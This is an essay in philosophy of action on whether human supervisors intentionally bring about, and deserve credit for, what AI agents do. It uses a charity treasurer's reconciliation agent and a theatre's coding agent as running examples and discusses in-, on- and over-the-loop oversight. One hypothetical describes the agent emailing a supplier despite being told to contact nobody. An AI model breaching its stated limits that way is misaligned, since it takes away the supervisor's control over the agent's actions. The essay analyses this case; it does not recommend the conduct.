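# Supervisory know-how and human credit for what AI agents do

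## Intentional action, know-how, credit and the three positions of the human supervisor

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking many steps with limited human direction. Its supervisor is the person who gives it the task and has the job of overseeing it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which a human supplies an end goal and some constraints, and the system works out the means. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination and leaves every turn to the car. When agents do more demanding work under this arrangement, it becomes unclear how much of the result can be attributed to the human. One answer is that the supervisor can still bring about a success intentionally, and deserve credit for it, if they have supervisory know-how, which is the competence to set acceptable limits for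 an agent, notice when it goes outside them and intervene effectively.

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity gives an agent the bank records and the ledger, tells it to reconcile the year's accounts without contacting anyone, and goes off to teach a class. Two hours later the books balance. The agent has found an invoice that the charity paid twice and has made all the corrections itself, leaving a note on each.

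Three questions about the treasurer can have different answers: whether she reconciled the accounts, whether she did it on purpose, and whether she deserves credit for how well it came out. If the agent's run also locked a colleague out of the ledger for the afternoon, she did that too, but by accident. If she would have accepted any ledger the agent handed back, she still got the accounts done, as she meant to, but their accuracy is not due to her. People can also get some credit for things they did not do themselves, as a coach does when a runner wins a race.

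### Intentional action

An intentional action is something a person does on purpose, under a given description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* shows why the description matters with an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A man flips a switch, which turns on the light, which alerts a burglar. Davidson took these to be three descriptions of one action. The man flipped the switch and turned on the light intentionally, but he did not intend to alert anyone. Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way the causal consequences of an intentional action supply further descriptions of what the person did.

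On that view, the treasurer did reconcile the accounts, since she typed an instruction on purpose and balanced books were a consequence. The view may be too permissive, because people who run a dishwasher say they washed the dishes, while people who hire a cleaner don't usually say they cleaned the flat. An AI agent falls between the two. It selects its own steps, as the cleaner does, but as Chai and Railton note, its goals still come mostly from the human who operates it. Ordinary usage probably won't settle whether the treasurer reconciled the accounts, and not much depends on the answer, because the accordion effect covers accidents as well. For credit, it matters more whether she did it intentionally, and under which description.

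The treasurer set out to reconcile the accounts. She didn't know that one of the hundreds of steps was moving the March refund to the travel budget. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney use a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that distinguishes the task from the step. An action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it and the person can answer without observing her own behaviour as a stranger would. Anscombe called this knowledge of what one is doing and why "practical knowledge". Zhang and Varshney imagine a man who has an AI tool draw part of his picture of a robot. If someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he can only reply that the AI drew it like that. They conclude that such tools reduce the user's practical knowledge and, with it, the user's intentional agency.

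That seems right about the shading but less convincing about the drawing as a whole, which the man can still explain. Another of Zhang and Varshney's examples supports the same point. A ship's captain in a storm knows the goal is safe harbour without observing every rope. They would reply that sailors can share the captain's purpose and an AI system cannot, so nobody can defer to its understanding as one defers to a colleague's. That reply is relevant to how much of the method a supervisor may leave unexplained, but it doesn't seem to affect the goal, which was the supervisor's from the start.

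The treasurer also does not know, while she teaches, whether the agent is succeeding. Davidson's carbon copier is in the same position. He presses hard to make ten copies at once, unsure whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet, and if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally. In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter construct an improved version of this case that centres on the person's control. They argue that it defeats any strong requirement that people know what they are doing when they do it intentionally. If they are right, the treasurer's ignorance during the run does not prevent her from acting intentionally.

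A person can want a result, act to get it and get it without bringing it about intentionally. Davidson also imagined a man who tries to shoot someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim. The man did not kill his victim intentionally, and a common explanation is that events did not follow his plan. The treasurer would get correct totals in much the same way if the agent made two bookkeeping errors that happened to cancel out.

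### Know-how

Know-how is knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing that something is the case. In *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, Carter and Andrada (2024) link it to intentional action with the principle that if a person intentionally does something, that person knows how to do it. The motivation for this principle is that intentional action requires control. A clown who tumbles for an audience and a klutz who trips may move identically, but only the clown controls the fall. Similarly, a tennis player who swats at a fly with her racket and happens to hit the ball over the net has not served intentionally, even if the serve is good.

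Philosophers disagree about what know-how is. Intellectualists hold that it is knowledge of facts, grasped in a practical way. Their opponents, following Gilbert Ryle, hold that it is a disposition or ability that does not reduce to such knowledge. Ryle's chief argument was that intellectualism leads to a regress. If acting intelligently always required contemplating a fact first, that contemplation could itself be done well or badly, so it would require a further act of contemplation before it. Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, objects that people can use knowledge without consciously entertaining it, though she adds that one version of the regress does not assume otherwise. Both camps widely accept the link between know-how and intentional action, so a judgement about the treasurer does not depend on settling the dispute.

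Ryle also observed that a chess player can show know-how by recognising the right move without making it. A supervisor who reads an agent's plan and sees that it is sound does something similar. Pavese separates know-how from skill because many mediocre painters know how to paint. Supervisory know-how presumably varies in quality too. If Pavese is right about skills in general, people become experts only through practice aimed at improving and fixing mistakes, whereas rote repetition produces a habit. A supervisor who repeatedly clicks "approve" by rote may therefore learn very little about oversight.

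Applying the principle requires an awkward choice about how to describe the treasurer's action. If the action is "reconciling the accounts", she has to know how to reconcile accounts. If it is "getting the accounts reconciled by an agent", she needs a somewhat different competence, which an excellent bookkeeper might lack. Supervisory know-how is this second kind of competence. This leaves open how much bookkeeping it includes.

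Carter and Andrada's argument suggests another route to the same result. They hold that the knowledge behind an intentional action can lie partly outside the head. For example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, drives from New York to Los Angeles using the route in his notebook, just as Inga drives it from memory. Someone might extend this to AI agents and count the agent's know-how as the treasurer's own. That would stretch the argument a long way, because Otto's notebook stores what he wrote in it, while the agent takes steps that the treasurer has never considered.

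### Credit

Credit is the attribution of a success to a person's competence. According to Pavese, an action that owes nothing to skill is due to luck, and the person who performed it gets no credit. The standard example is a novice at darts who hits the bullseye on the first throw.

Credit in this sense is separate from ownership, payment, legal authorship and moral praise, though they often accompany it. The charity owns the treasurer's ledger, whoever deserves credit for its accuracy. If the charity pays her a fixed fee, she earns the same for a lucky result as for a skilful one. Legal authorship depends on the tests a legal system adopts, and a court could name someone who was merely lucky as the author. A burglar who opens a difficult safe deserves full credit for opening it, but not moral praise.

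### The view in four premises

The view that supervisory know-how can earn such credit comes from no single author. It combines claims from action theory, epistemology and research on automation. In this view, a corridor is the range of results (an outcome corridor) or methods (a means corridor) that a supervisor accepts, and a departure is an action or result that falls outside it. For the treasurer, the outcome corridor is books that balance against the bank records, and the means corridor includes "contact nobody".

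1. Control makes a success one's own doing. A result that a person merely wanted, and that luck delivered, is not that person's intentional action.
2. Supervision can be a form of control. A person who is ready and able to correct a process can control it even if it never needs correcting. Philosophers call this kind of control guidance.
3. Supervisory know-how is what makes supervision control. Someone who cannot set a corridor, notice departures from it and intervene is only waiting for the result.
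4. So credit for a success should vary with how far the supervisor exercised that know-how in bringing it about.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that readiness to correct can amount to control, and that claim needs a theory of control to support it. Carter and a co-author review theories on which control excludes luck because it requires knowledge, either of facts or of how to do things, and conclude that none of them works. Someone who ties control to know-how could make the weaker claim that know-how is how supervisors get control in practice, even if control does not consist in it. But then a supervisor might get control in some other way, and credit would presumably depend on that control rather than on know-how.

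The conclusion that credit should vary also assumes that something here comes in degrees. In *Autonomy as Practical Understanding*, Hadisi treats intentional action itself as a matter of degree, depending on how much practical knowledge the person has. A defender of the conclusion doesn't need this claim, because credit could vary even if an action is simply intentional or not.

### In, on, out of and over the loop

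What a supervisor can do during a run depends on her position relative to it. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) illustrate two of the positions with the Patriot missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a human operator authorises the engagement. The operator is in the loop, meaning that a human must approve or choose steps before they take effect. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, meaning that a human monitors the system, which acts unless she steps in.

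Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. No decision is made without the gate, while the switch can redirect a process that would otherwise continue by itself. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, even if it has become routine. They regard the difference between gate and switch as one of kind, although older scales of automation treat it as one of degree.

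When the human supervisor is out of the loop, no human can step in during the agent's run. For example, emergency braking in a self-driving car happens too fast for anyone to correct. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which examines a public collection of specifications for running coding agents in repeated cycles, uses "out of the loop" more loosely, for an agent that acts alone with occasional guidance. The stricter sense is better for judging credit, because occasional guidance during a run already gives the human some control. In the same collection, 36 percent of the specifications include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that affect live systems.

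A supervisor's position is always relative to a particular decision. The car that Baum and Laux describe asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses routes that the human can override, and brakes on its own, so one driver can be in, on and out of the loop within a minute. The treasurer could have approved every correction, watched the corrections appear, ready to stop the agent, or gone to teach her class. She could also have gone to class while the agent handled ordinary entries, but required it to wait for her approval before it moved any money.

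Singh and Szajnfarber (*Preposition Salad*, 2025) complain that academia, government and industry use the loop terms inconsistently, and they offer a fuller framework. It includes humans under the loop, whose behaviour an AI system controls or influences; humans along the loop, who work on related tasks in parallel with the system; and humans over the loop. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) describe the human over the loop as holding power over the system's goals and constraints. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, 2026) connect this position with anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the conditions of a run beforehand and revises them after inspecting it.

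A person can be over the loop and out of it at the same time. The treasurer cannot stop the agent while she is in her classroom, but she decided what it should do and forbade it to contact anyone. She can also read its notes and change the instructions for next year. She is over the loop only if she can make such changes. Baum and Laux count a constraint that nobody can revisit as system design, with no corrective role for the human.

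All of these labels describe an arrangement without specifying how competent the person in it is. Two treasurers might give the same instruction, leave for the same two hours and come back to the same ledger. One knows what a sound reconciliation looks like and would have caught an invented transaction. The other would have filed the ledger whatever it contained. On the view above, their credit differs even though their position is the same.

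The same gap exists with a human in the loop. A person who must click "approve" on every decision without exercising judgement is necessary to the process, but Baum and Laux do not count them as an overseer. They reserve that word for someone whose systematic preparation and position enable them to monitor consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce risk substantially. They find the same contrast in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation is usually read as requiring a human somewhere in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that users can oversee AI agents only if builders deliberately provide mechanisms for it, though many people believe that a human in the loop is enough.

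*Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, by Singh and Szajnfarber, simulates leading troops along a route that might contain mines. An AI system alone averaged 75.6 minutes and 0.26 mines hit per run. Humans alone hit none but took 212 minutes. Human-AI collaboration also hit none and took 101.8 minutes. In the arrangement with a human approver, that person had five minutes to decide whether the confidence levels were acceptable, and sent a stretch of route back for fresh analysis if the odds were even or worse. This is encouraging for human approval, but the simulated approver had a sensible rule and always followed it. Someone who approved everything would have added delay without reducing the number of mines hit.

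### What a supervisor does

To describe a supervisor's competence, we have to start with the supervisor's tasks. Thomas Sheridan, who based his theory of supervisory control on research on people who oversee automated machinery, divided the role into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Baum and colleagues apply these functions to AI agents. The table compares their account with the three parts of supervisory know-how.

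| Function | What the supervisor of an AI agent does | Part of supervisory know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what task the agent should do and how | Setting limits |
| Teach | Configures and prompts the agent accordingly | Setting limits |
| Monitor | Watches the run for deviations and failures | Noticing departures |
| Intervene | Steps in when the run requires it | Intervening |
| Learn | Inspects the run and decides what to change next time | Improves all three |

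The fit is imprecise in places. Setting limits takes both planning and teaching, because a plan is useless if the supervisor cannot convey it. Learning has no corresponding part, but without it a supervisor would be no more competent on the hundredth run than on the first. Learning also involves noticing departures, though only after the agent has finished.

A supervisor's position determines which of these functions she can perform during a run. In the loop or on it, she can monitor and intervene while the agent works. Out of the loop, she can do neither, and has to show her competence in planning and teaching beforehand and in learning afterwards. Baum and colleagues expect supervision of AI agents in general to shift toward the out-of-the-loop position, because close monitoring defeats the purpose of giving the work to an agent. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent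 handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining minor requests. If she reviewed each action properly, she would be making every decision herself again. She can still specify in advance which messages the agent must pass to her, and check the log later to see whether it did.

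## Why being ready to correct a process can count as doing it

### The coasting driver

The idea that readiness can amount to control comes from Harry Frankfurt's essay "The Problem of Action" (1978). Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car, because he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively.

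Frankfurt tried to explain what makes a movement an action by looking at how the person relates to the movement while it is happening, whereas Davidson and his followers looked at its causes, such as the person's beliefs and desires. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends Frankfurt's approach and explains why guidance has to be a passive kind of control. If controlling something were itself an action, defining action in terms of control would be circular.

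Frankfurt's two requirements can fail separately. A driver who has nodded off is not prepared to intervene, and a driver whose brakes and steering have failed may be prepared but can't. Either car might still reach the bottom safely, along the same path a guided car would have taken, so an uneventful descent doesn't show whether anyone was guiding it. Likewise, if nobody stepped in during an agent's run, the log alone isn't enough to tell whether the supervisor was ready to.

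The case doesn't settle much about AI agents, though, because a coasting car isn't trying to get anywhere. Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when some mechanism is ready to compensate for interference. That readiness is sometimes the person's own guidance, but sometimes the mechanism is one we can't identify with the person, as presumably when someone shivers in the cold. An AI agent's run is also purposive, since the agent tries another format if a bank file won't load. But the agent makes that adjustment itself, so from the treasurer's point of view the run looks more like shivering than like steering. To guide it, she needs to be ready to make corrections too.

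Two parties may be able to guide the same process. In a case Di Nucci discusses, Ian shoots at Jen while an invisible superhero looks on. In one version, the superhero takes over the bullet halfway and steers it where Ian meant it to go. Di Nucci concludes that the superhero killed Jen and Ian did not. In another version, Ian's shot is accurate, and the superhero could intervene but doesn't need to. Di Nucci suggests that in this version both had guidance and both killed Jen intentionally.

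The supervisor's case is stronger because guidance can be shared. The steered bullet is more worrying, because an AI agent steers throughout. The relevant difference is probably that Ian has no control over the superhero, whom he doesn't know about and couldn't stop, whereas the treasurer chose the agent, gave it its task and can reject what it produces. If she can use those powers in practice, the agent's steering is one of the things she is ready to correct; otherwise, she is in Ian's position.

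The driver can also see the road the whole time, while the treasurer is in a classroom. She can't intervene during those two hours, so she fails Frankfurt's second requirement. She may still meet it over a longer period, if nothing the agent does becomes final until she has read its notes and had a chance to undo its corrections. This works for ledger entries but not for irreversible steps, such as emailing a donor, where she has to be ready to intervene before the agent acts.

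Di Nucci says that a full account of action based on guidance would have to show that guidance is sufficient for agency as well as necessary, but his paper does not develop one.

### Control as repeatable success

Frankfurt's "more or less effectively" leaves open how effective a person has to be. Joshua Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021) gives a more exact account, which Carter and Shepherd summarise in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* (2023). On this account, a person exercises control when their behaviour matches their plan closely enough and follows a causal route that reliably leads to success in circumstances of that kind. To judge reliability, we imagine the same attempt under many normal variations and ask how often it would succeed.

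This separates control from luck. A novice golfer's hole-in-one matches the plan perfectly, but a slightly different gust or swing would have spoiled it, whereas an expert's short putt would still go in despite most such changes. Control also comes in degrees. Carter and Shepherd describe someone who can raise their chance of success from 40 to 60 percent by concentrating, which gives them more control even though they will still fail two times in five.

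Shepherd's account also helps explain why the coasting driver's readiness matters. If a dog ran into the road or there were ice on the bend, in most such cases the alert driver would still get the car down safely and the sleeping driver would not. Their actual descents were identical, but only the alert driver could reliably repeat a safe descent under different conditions. On this account, control depends on what would have happened as well as on what did, so someone can have it without intervening.

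Suppose the treasurer's agent, left alone, would reconcile the accounts correctly in 80 of 100 varied months, and she would spot and repair 15 of the 20 failures. Together they would succeed in 95 months, whereas someone who files whatever the agent returns would succeed in 80. Her readiness to correct the agent accounts for the difference, although in any given month she may find nothing to correct.

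The other 80 months are a harder case, because their reliability comes from the agent. A person with no competence could also succeed reliably by using an excellent agent. Supervision counts as the supervisor's control only if some of the reliability depends on her (the next section covers whether she could instead borrow the agent's know-how). If the agent never failed, she could not add any reliability by correcting it.

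The treasurer could still control what such an agent was doing. Carter and Shepherd attribute to the philosopher John Bishop the view that a person has control if, across a wide range of cases, a different intention would have led to correspondingly different behaviour. Here, that would mean, for example, that the agent would have kept restricted grants in separate accounts if she had wanted it to. If it would have produced the same ledger whatever she asked for, she wasn't directing it.

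Whether someone has control depends on which variations in circumstances count. Carter and Shepherd imagine a baseball player who hits superbly against left-handers throwing fastballs (.350) and badly against everyone else (.150). When he gets a hit off a left-hander's fastball, he has control over that hit. Similarly, the treasurer might have control over the accounts in an ordinary year but not in the year the charity merges with another. Anyone judging her case should fix the range of circumstances before looking at the result, because otherwise they can always find a range narrow enough to make a success look reliable.

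### Whether the supervisor has to know that it is working

Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese require more than reliability. They hold that whoever does something intentionally knows that they are doing it, and knows this in virtue of knowing how to do it. They derive this from the claims that people who act intentionally are in control of what they are doing, and that being in control of doing something amounts to knowing, through the exercise of one's know-how, that one is doing it.

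Beddor and Pavese support the link between control and knowledge with a story about Artemis. She shoots at a papier-mâché statue of a deer, and the arrow goes through it and hits a real deer that happens to be standing behind it. Artemis correctly believes that she is shooting a deer, but she doesn't know it, and shooting the deer isn't under her control. Beddor and Pavese infer that she lacks control because she lacks knowledge.

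Supervisors would find this condition hard to meet. Suppose the agent is reconciling the accounts correctly while the treasurer teaches. She is confident that it is, because it usually succeeds, but she doesn't seem to know it, since one run in five goes wrong and she can't tell from her classroom whether this is one of them. It would follow that she is not intentionally reconciling the accounts correctly, though she might be intentionally doing something less ambitious, such as having an agent work on them.

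#### The will and the carbon copies

The best-known counterexample to conditions of this kind is Davidson's carbon copier, who is unsure whether all ten copies are coming out. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) also describes a man who writes a will to provide for his children and may doubt until his death that it will work. In Davidson's view, if the man is providing for them, he is doing it intentionally. He is closer to a supervisor than the copier is because, like the treasurer, he sets the terms in advance and is absent when others carry them out.

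Michael Thompson and Will Small reply that the copier's story covers two different cases. *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (Kirley 2022) calls them Mundane Copier and Desperate Copier. The mundane copier can check the stack and write again if some sheets came out blank. He knows that he is making ten copies even if the present attempt falls short, just as someone can know that she is driving to a friend's house while she is taking a wrong turn. The desperate copier gets only one attempt. He doesn't know that he is making ten copies, but Thompson and Small deny that he makes them intentionally if he succeeds. Thompson compares the desperate copier's attempt to buying a lottery ticket.

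Thompson and Small's distinction between the mundane and the desperate copier is useful for supervisors. If the treasurer can read the ledger after class and send the agent back to fix it, she resembles the mundane copier. She knows that she is getting the accounts reconciled, though not whether this run will be enough. If the agent's last step is instead to submit the accounts to a regulator who accepts no amendments, she resembles the desperate copier. On their view, a supervisor who is confident but not certain acts intentionally when she can check and repeat the work, and is merely lucky when she can't.

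#### The home-run hitter

Shepherd and Carter think the comparison with a lottery ignores skill. They imagine the greatest baseball hitter of all time, whom they call Pujols, after Albert Pujols. He intends to hit a home run, believes as he swings that he is hitting one, and hits it with exquisite control. In their view, he hits it intentionally but doesn't know that he is hitting it, because he would so often fail in similar circumstances. Even the players with the highest home-run rates in major-league history hit one in fewer than a tenth of their at-bats.

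Shepherd and Carter also offer a version about base hits, for readers who may think home runs are too rare to be intentional. In 2003 the real Pujols had a batting average of .359, when the average player's was .263. He failed almost two times in three, far too often to know in mid-swing that he was getting a hit. Still, he beat the average through control rather than luck. They add domestic examples, such as a cook who tries to crack eggs without spilling any and often fails. Their general claim is that people can act intentionally even when they could have failed so easily that they don't know they are succeeding.

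If that is right, the treasurer doesn't even need a second attempt, as long as her control helps to explain the success. An agent that succeeds eight times in ten does far better than Pujols, but this comparison makes the treasurer look more competent than she may be, because the success rate that counts as competent varies from one activity to another. Shepherd and Carter remark that someone who falls off a bicycle four times in ten probably can't ride one. Reconciling a small charity's accounts seems more like riding a bicycle than hitting a fastball.

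#### Replies on behalf of the knowledge condition

One could reply that people can know something even if they could easily have been wrong. Shepherd and Carter answer that other theories of knowledge lead to the same conclusion about Pujols. For example, Ernest Sosa holds that knowledge comes from a highly reliable competence to form true beliefs. They think the required reliability is closer to 90 percent than to Pujols's batting average.

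Pavese's more promising reply is that the knowledge can be about probabilities. If a gust could easily divert his arrow, an archer may not know that he will hit the target, but he can know that his way of shooting is likely enough to hit it in normal conditions. This fits a supervisor who is confident but uncertain, like the treasurer. She knows that her way of getting the accounts reconciled is likely to work, and on Pavese's view that could be all the knowledge she needs.

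Shepherd and Carter object using the example of two basketball players. Ticha believes that a shot has about a 25 percent chance of going in when the chance is really 50 percent. Marcus makes about 35 percent of his shots and believes that every one is going in. Both seem to score intentionally at times, despite their false beliefs. This is a good objection to a general theory of intentional action, but it has less force for supervision. Marcus can shoot just as well while overconfident, but a treasurer with the same confidence would see no point in checking the ledger. Supervisors use their estimates of how likely failure is to decide how closely to look, so a roughly accurate estimate may be part of supervisory competence even if intentional action in general doesn't require one.

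Beddor and Pavese also suggest a weaker condition, under which people need only know that they are doing something as a means to their goal. Carter and Shepherd reply that the means can be risky too. The footballer Megan Rapinoe might take a free kick with a spin that she gets right only 65 percent of the time. A different problem is that almost all supervisors meet the weaker condition. The treasurer knows that she gave the agent an instruction, but someone who would accept any ledger also knows that they gave one.

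#### Whether control is a kind of knowledge

Carter and Shepherd also suspect that the theory of control behind Beddor and Pavese's condition is circular. The theory explains control in terms of exercising know-how, and exercising know-how seems to involve carrying out an intention in the right way rather than by accident. But the most natural explanation of "the right way" is that the person is in control.

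They also argue that people can have control without knowledge. In an example they take from Sosa, a trainee pilot named Simone wakes up strapped into a cockpit that could easily have been a simulator. Today it is a real plane, and she hits real targets with well-controlled shots, but she doesn't know that the targets are real. Similarly, a supervisor might not be able to tell whether her agent was working on the live ledger or a test copy. If it was the live one, her ignorance wouldn't make her instructions and checks any worse.

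Besides denying that control requires knowing that one is succeeding, Carter and Shepherd deny that it requires knowing how, at least if know-how is knowledge of facts. They imagine a skilled batter facing an unfamiliar underhand pitch. He has no opinion about whether his usual method will work, but he tries it and hits the ball. His success wasn't a fluke, so he had control, even though he didn't know beforehand that this was a way to hit the ball.

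The result is different if know-how is an ability. Carter and Shepherd say that control is most plausibly identical to an ability suited to the particular circumstances. If know-how is an ability, the claim that supervisory know-how makes supervision count as control is safe from counterexamples but close to trivial. If know-how is knowledge of facts, there could be exceptions, such as a supervisor who tries her usual checks on a new agent with no idea whether they will work, and finds that they do.

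### Lucky success and surprising success

Kirley keeps the principle that intentional action requires know-how, but denies that people have to know that they have it. He argues that Thompson and Small confuse success that is a fluke with success that merely surprises the person. For Kirley, a success is a fluke when it doesn't manifest know-how. In one example, a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die and wins unless that number comes up. The player has a five-in-six chance, so winning would hardly be a surprise, but it is still luck. But a dancer with stage fright may be amazed to get a difficult move right at a recital and still have done it intentionally.

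The die player's odds are slightly better than those of a treasurer whose agent succeeds eight times in ten. If the treasurer would have filed any ledger the agent returned, she is in much the same position as the player, because she contributes nothing to her good odds. Her confidence in the ledger may be entirely justified, but she doesn't control whether it is correct.

Doubt doesn't rule out know-how either. Kirley describes a pianist, Michelle, who hasn't practised for a long time and wonders whether she can still play the *Moonlight Sonata*. She plays it, which shows that she still knew how. He compares her with a deaf pianist who has to wait for a friend to listen to a recording and report back. The deaf pianist finds out later how she played, but she may play just as skilfully. By the same reasoning, having to wait until after class to see the ledger doesn't make the treasurer's know-how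 any worse.

Kirley, drawing on Ryle, distinguishes know-how from luck by asking whether we can judge the person to have chosen and carried out the means more or less intelligently, given the goal. Suppose a chess player knows that one of two procedures will force checkmate but can't remember which. He picks one arbitrarily and wins. His choice was neither clever nor stupid, so the win was lucky. A treasurer who receives different ledgers from two runs and keeps the correct one for no reason she could give is lucky in the same way.

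Misunderstanding can also undermine know-how. In an example that Kirley adapts from Katherine Hawley, Susie believes that her smoking annoys her brother, but he is actually annoyed by her tapping on the cigarette tin while she smokes. She would succeed if she tried to annoy him, but she doesn't know how to. Similarly, a supervisor may attribute good results to her elaborate prompt when they come from the bank's tidy records. She would discover her mistake only when the records became messy.

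Kirley also offers defenders of the knowledge condition a partial answer to the baseball cases. The best way to swing depends on what the pitcher is about to do, which the batter can't know, so the batter's choice of means isn't fully intelligent and the hit is arguably not intentional. He accepts that this answer may not cover reliable methods that are merely hard to carry out. It doesn't help much with the egg case, which involves no opponent with a strategy, and it wouldn't give a reason to deny that the treasurer acted intentionally unless her agent were working against her.

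### A result that arrives by the wrong route

A person can get exactly what they wanted in a way that has little to do with their competence. Suppose the treasurer expects the agent to match each ledger entry with the bank records, but one payment of £640 matches nothing. Although it was told to contact nobody, the agent emails the supplier. The message happens to reach an unusually conscientious temporary clerk, who spends her morning searching old files, discovers that the supplier recorded the payment under another customer's name, and sends a corrected statement. The agent uses it to complete the reconciliation, and the books balance.

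The treasurer wanted accurate books and her instruction led to them, so the result is inside her outcome corridor. But it came about much as the death did in the wild-pigs example, which Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett. On Shepherd's account, the problem is that this was not a reliable route to accurate books, because the email would probably have gone unanswered if anyone else had opened it.

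Di Nucci argues that requiring events to follow the person's plan doesn't solve the problem, because someone can invent a new accident to fit any plan. Suppose the gunman planned to hit his victim in the chest and does, but a bulletproof vest stops the bullet, and the impact knocks the victim onto a knife. If we add that the bullet itself must do the killing, someone could devise another accident, and eventually the plan would contain more detail than anyone has in mind when they act. Di Nucci adds that people often care only about the end, especially when the means are morally neutral.

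A means corridor avoids part of this difficulty because it is a range of acceptable methods rather than a single one. If the agent had traced the £640 using only the ledger and the bank records, its method would have been acceptable even if it used a statistical technique the treasurer had never heard of. Her instruction to contact nobody rules out the email without requiring her to foresee the conscientious clerk. Because she set the limit beforehand, she can't decide afterwards that whatever happened to work was part of her plan.

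But the corridor doesn't guarantee that the treasurer is in control. Two bookkeeping errors can cancel out without the agent contacting anyone. Similarly, Ian's bullet went where he had planned, but only because the superhero steered it. So to be in control, the treasurer has to be able to tell when something has gone wrong, even if the totals look right.

She could also gain some control over the result after the run. Suppose she reads the agent's notes, finds the email and checks the supplier's correction against the bank records before accepting the ledger. If she would have rejected a false correction, it is no longer just luck that the ledger she accepts is accurate. But checking the correction doesn't mean she intentionally contacted the supplier.

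A person's intention can also cause their own movement by accident. Davidson imagines a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold without choosing to. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. Similarly, a supervisor could realise that she ought to stop her agent, panic, and knock her laptop to the floor, which ends the run just before the agent deletes a file. Her wish to stop the agent caused it to stop, but through panic rather than any competence at intervening.

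### The standard that survives

A supervisor has a good claim to have brought about a result intentionally through an AI agent if she meets four conditions.

1. **She was aiming at the result, under the description in question.** This is the least controversial condition. The treasurer was aiming at accurate accounts, but not at moving one particular refund.
2. **She was prepared to correct the process, and able to do so effectively, while correction could still make a difference.** This comes from Frankfurt. It is disputed whether guidance is enough for action, and his example doesn't show that a person can guide something that also steers itself.
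3. **Her instructions and her readiness to correct made success more repeatable, across a range of circumstances fixed in advance.** This adapts Shepherd's account of control. Someone with a different theory of control could reject it, and people who accept it may still disagree about the range.
4. **The result came by a route inside her means corridor, or she verified it independently before accepting it.** This is a practical safeguard. It will catch many deviant cases, but no agreed theory says exactly which routes are deviant.

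These conditions don't require her to know, during the run, that the agent is succeeding, but Beddor and Pavese would add that requirement. It makes little difference when she can inspect the work and have it redone, because she can then know that she is getting the job done even if the present run fails. But it matters a lot when the agent has only one attempt and nobody can reverse it. If she is confident but not certain, Thompson and Small would call her success lucky, while Shepherd and Carter's position and Kirley's both allow it to be intentional if it came from her competence. Anyone judging such a case should therefore say which view they are relying on.

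## What the supervisor must know how to do

A supervisor might need to know how to do the task, how to get it done, or how to supervise the work. The treasurer may well know all three, so her case doesn't show which one matters. The three are easier to separate when a manager who can't program oversees a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and tests software.

### Three people and a refund program

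Suppose a theatre wants a program that works out refunds for returned tickets, and three members of staff could each give the job to a coding agent. Omar is a programmer who could write it himself in a weekend. But he has never worked with an agent, he approves whatever it proposes, and he doesn't know that school groups have their own refund rules. Lena can't program, but she knows this agent usually produces working software. She describes what she wants and installs whatever comes back.

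The manager can't program either. She writes out the refund rules, including the exceptions for schools, and has the agent run its program on a copy of the booking records. She compares the results with 300 refunds her staff worked out by hand last year. If they don't match, she sends the program back. She can also return to the old procedure at any time.

All three might end up with the same correct program. Omar knows how to write one, Lena knows how to get one written, and the manager knows how to supervise the writing. By the standard in the previous section, the manager has the best claim to have intentionally brought about correct refunds, because her rules and comparison make them more likely across the range of bookings the theatre receives. Omar's skill could have done the same, but he didn't use it.

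The difference between these competences could matter in court. Carter and Andrada imagine a hacking trial in which the defence lawyer says the client doesn't know how to hack or even write code. If true, this seems to count strongly against the charge that he hacked the servers intentionally. It would count for much less if he had a capable coding agent, since he might still have known how to get the servers hacked.

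### Knowing how by way of an expert

Xiaoxing Zhang (2023) argues in *Practical knowledge without practical expertise* that people can know how to do something through other people's skills, and calls this "outsourced" know-how. In one example, Rachel plans to visit the basilica of Sacré-Cœur on her first trip to Paris. She doesn't know where it is, but she will ask at the station's information centre. Zhang holds that she already knows how to reach it. In another example, Simon goes to a hospital with a stomach ache, where a doctor finds and treats gastric ulcers. Zhang holds that Simon knows how to cure his stomach ache.

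This seems to follow from both main theories of know-how. If know-how is an ability, Simon has it, because he would normally succeed if he tried. If it is knowledge of facts, he also has it, because he knows that going to a hospital is a way to cure his stomach ache and knows in practice how to make an appointment and describe his symptoms. He doesn't know how the treatment works, but Zhang points out that doctors can intentionally prescribe a drug without knowing its chemistry, provided they know it is effective.

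Zhang also argues that it would be rational for Simon to keep trying to book an appointment even if booking were tedious, and that the best explanation is that he knows treatment will work. We also sometimes talk as if people like Simon have know-how. When his mother asks whether he knows how to cure his stomach ache, "I'll see a doctor" is a good answer because she is worried about his health.

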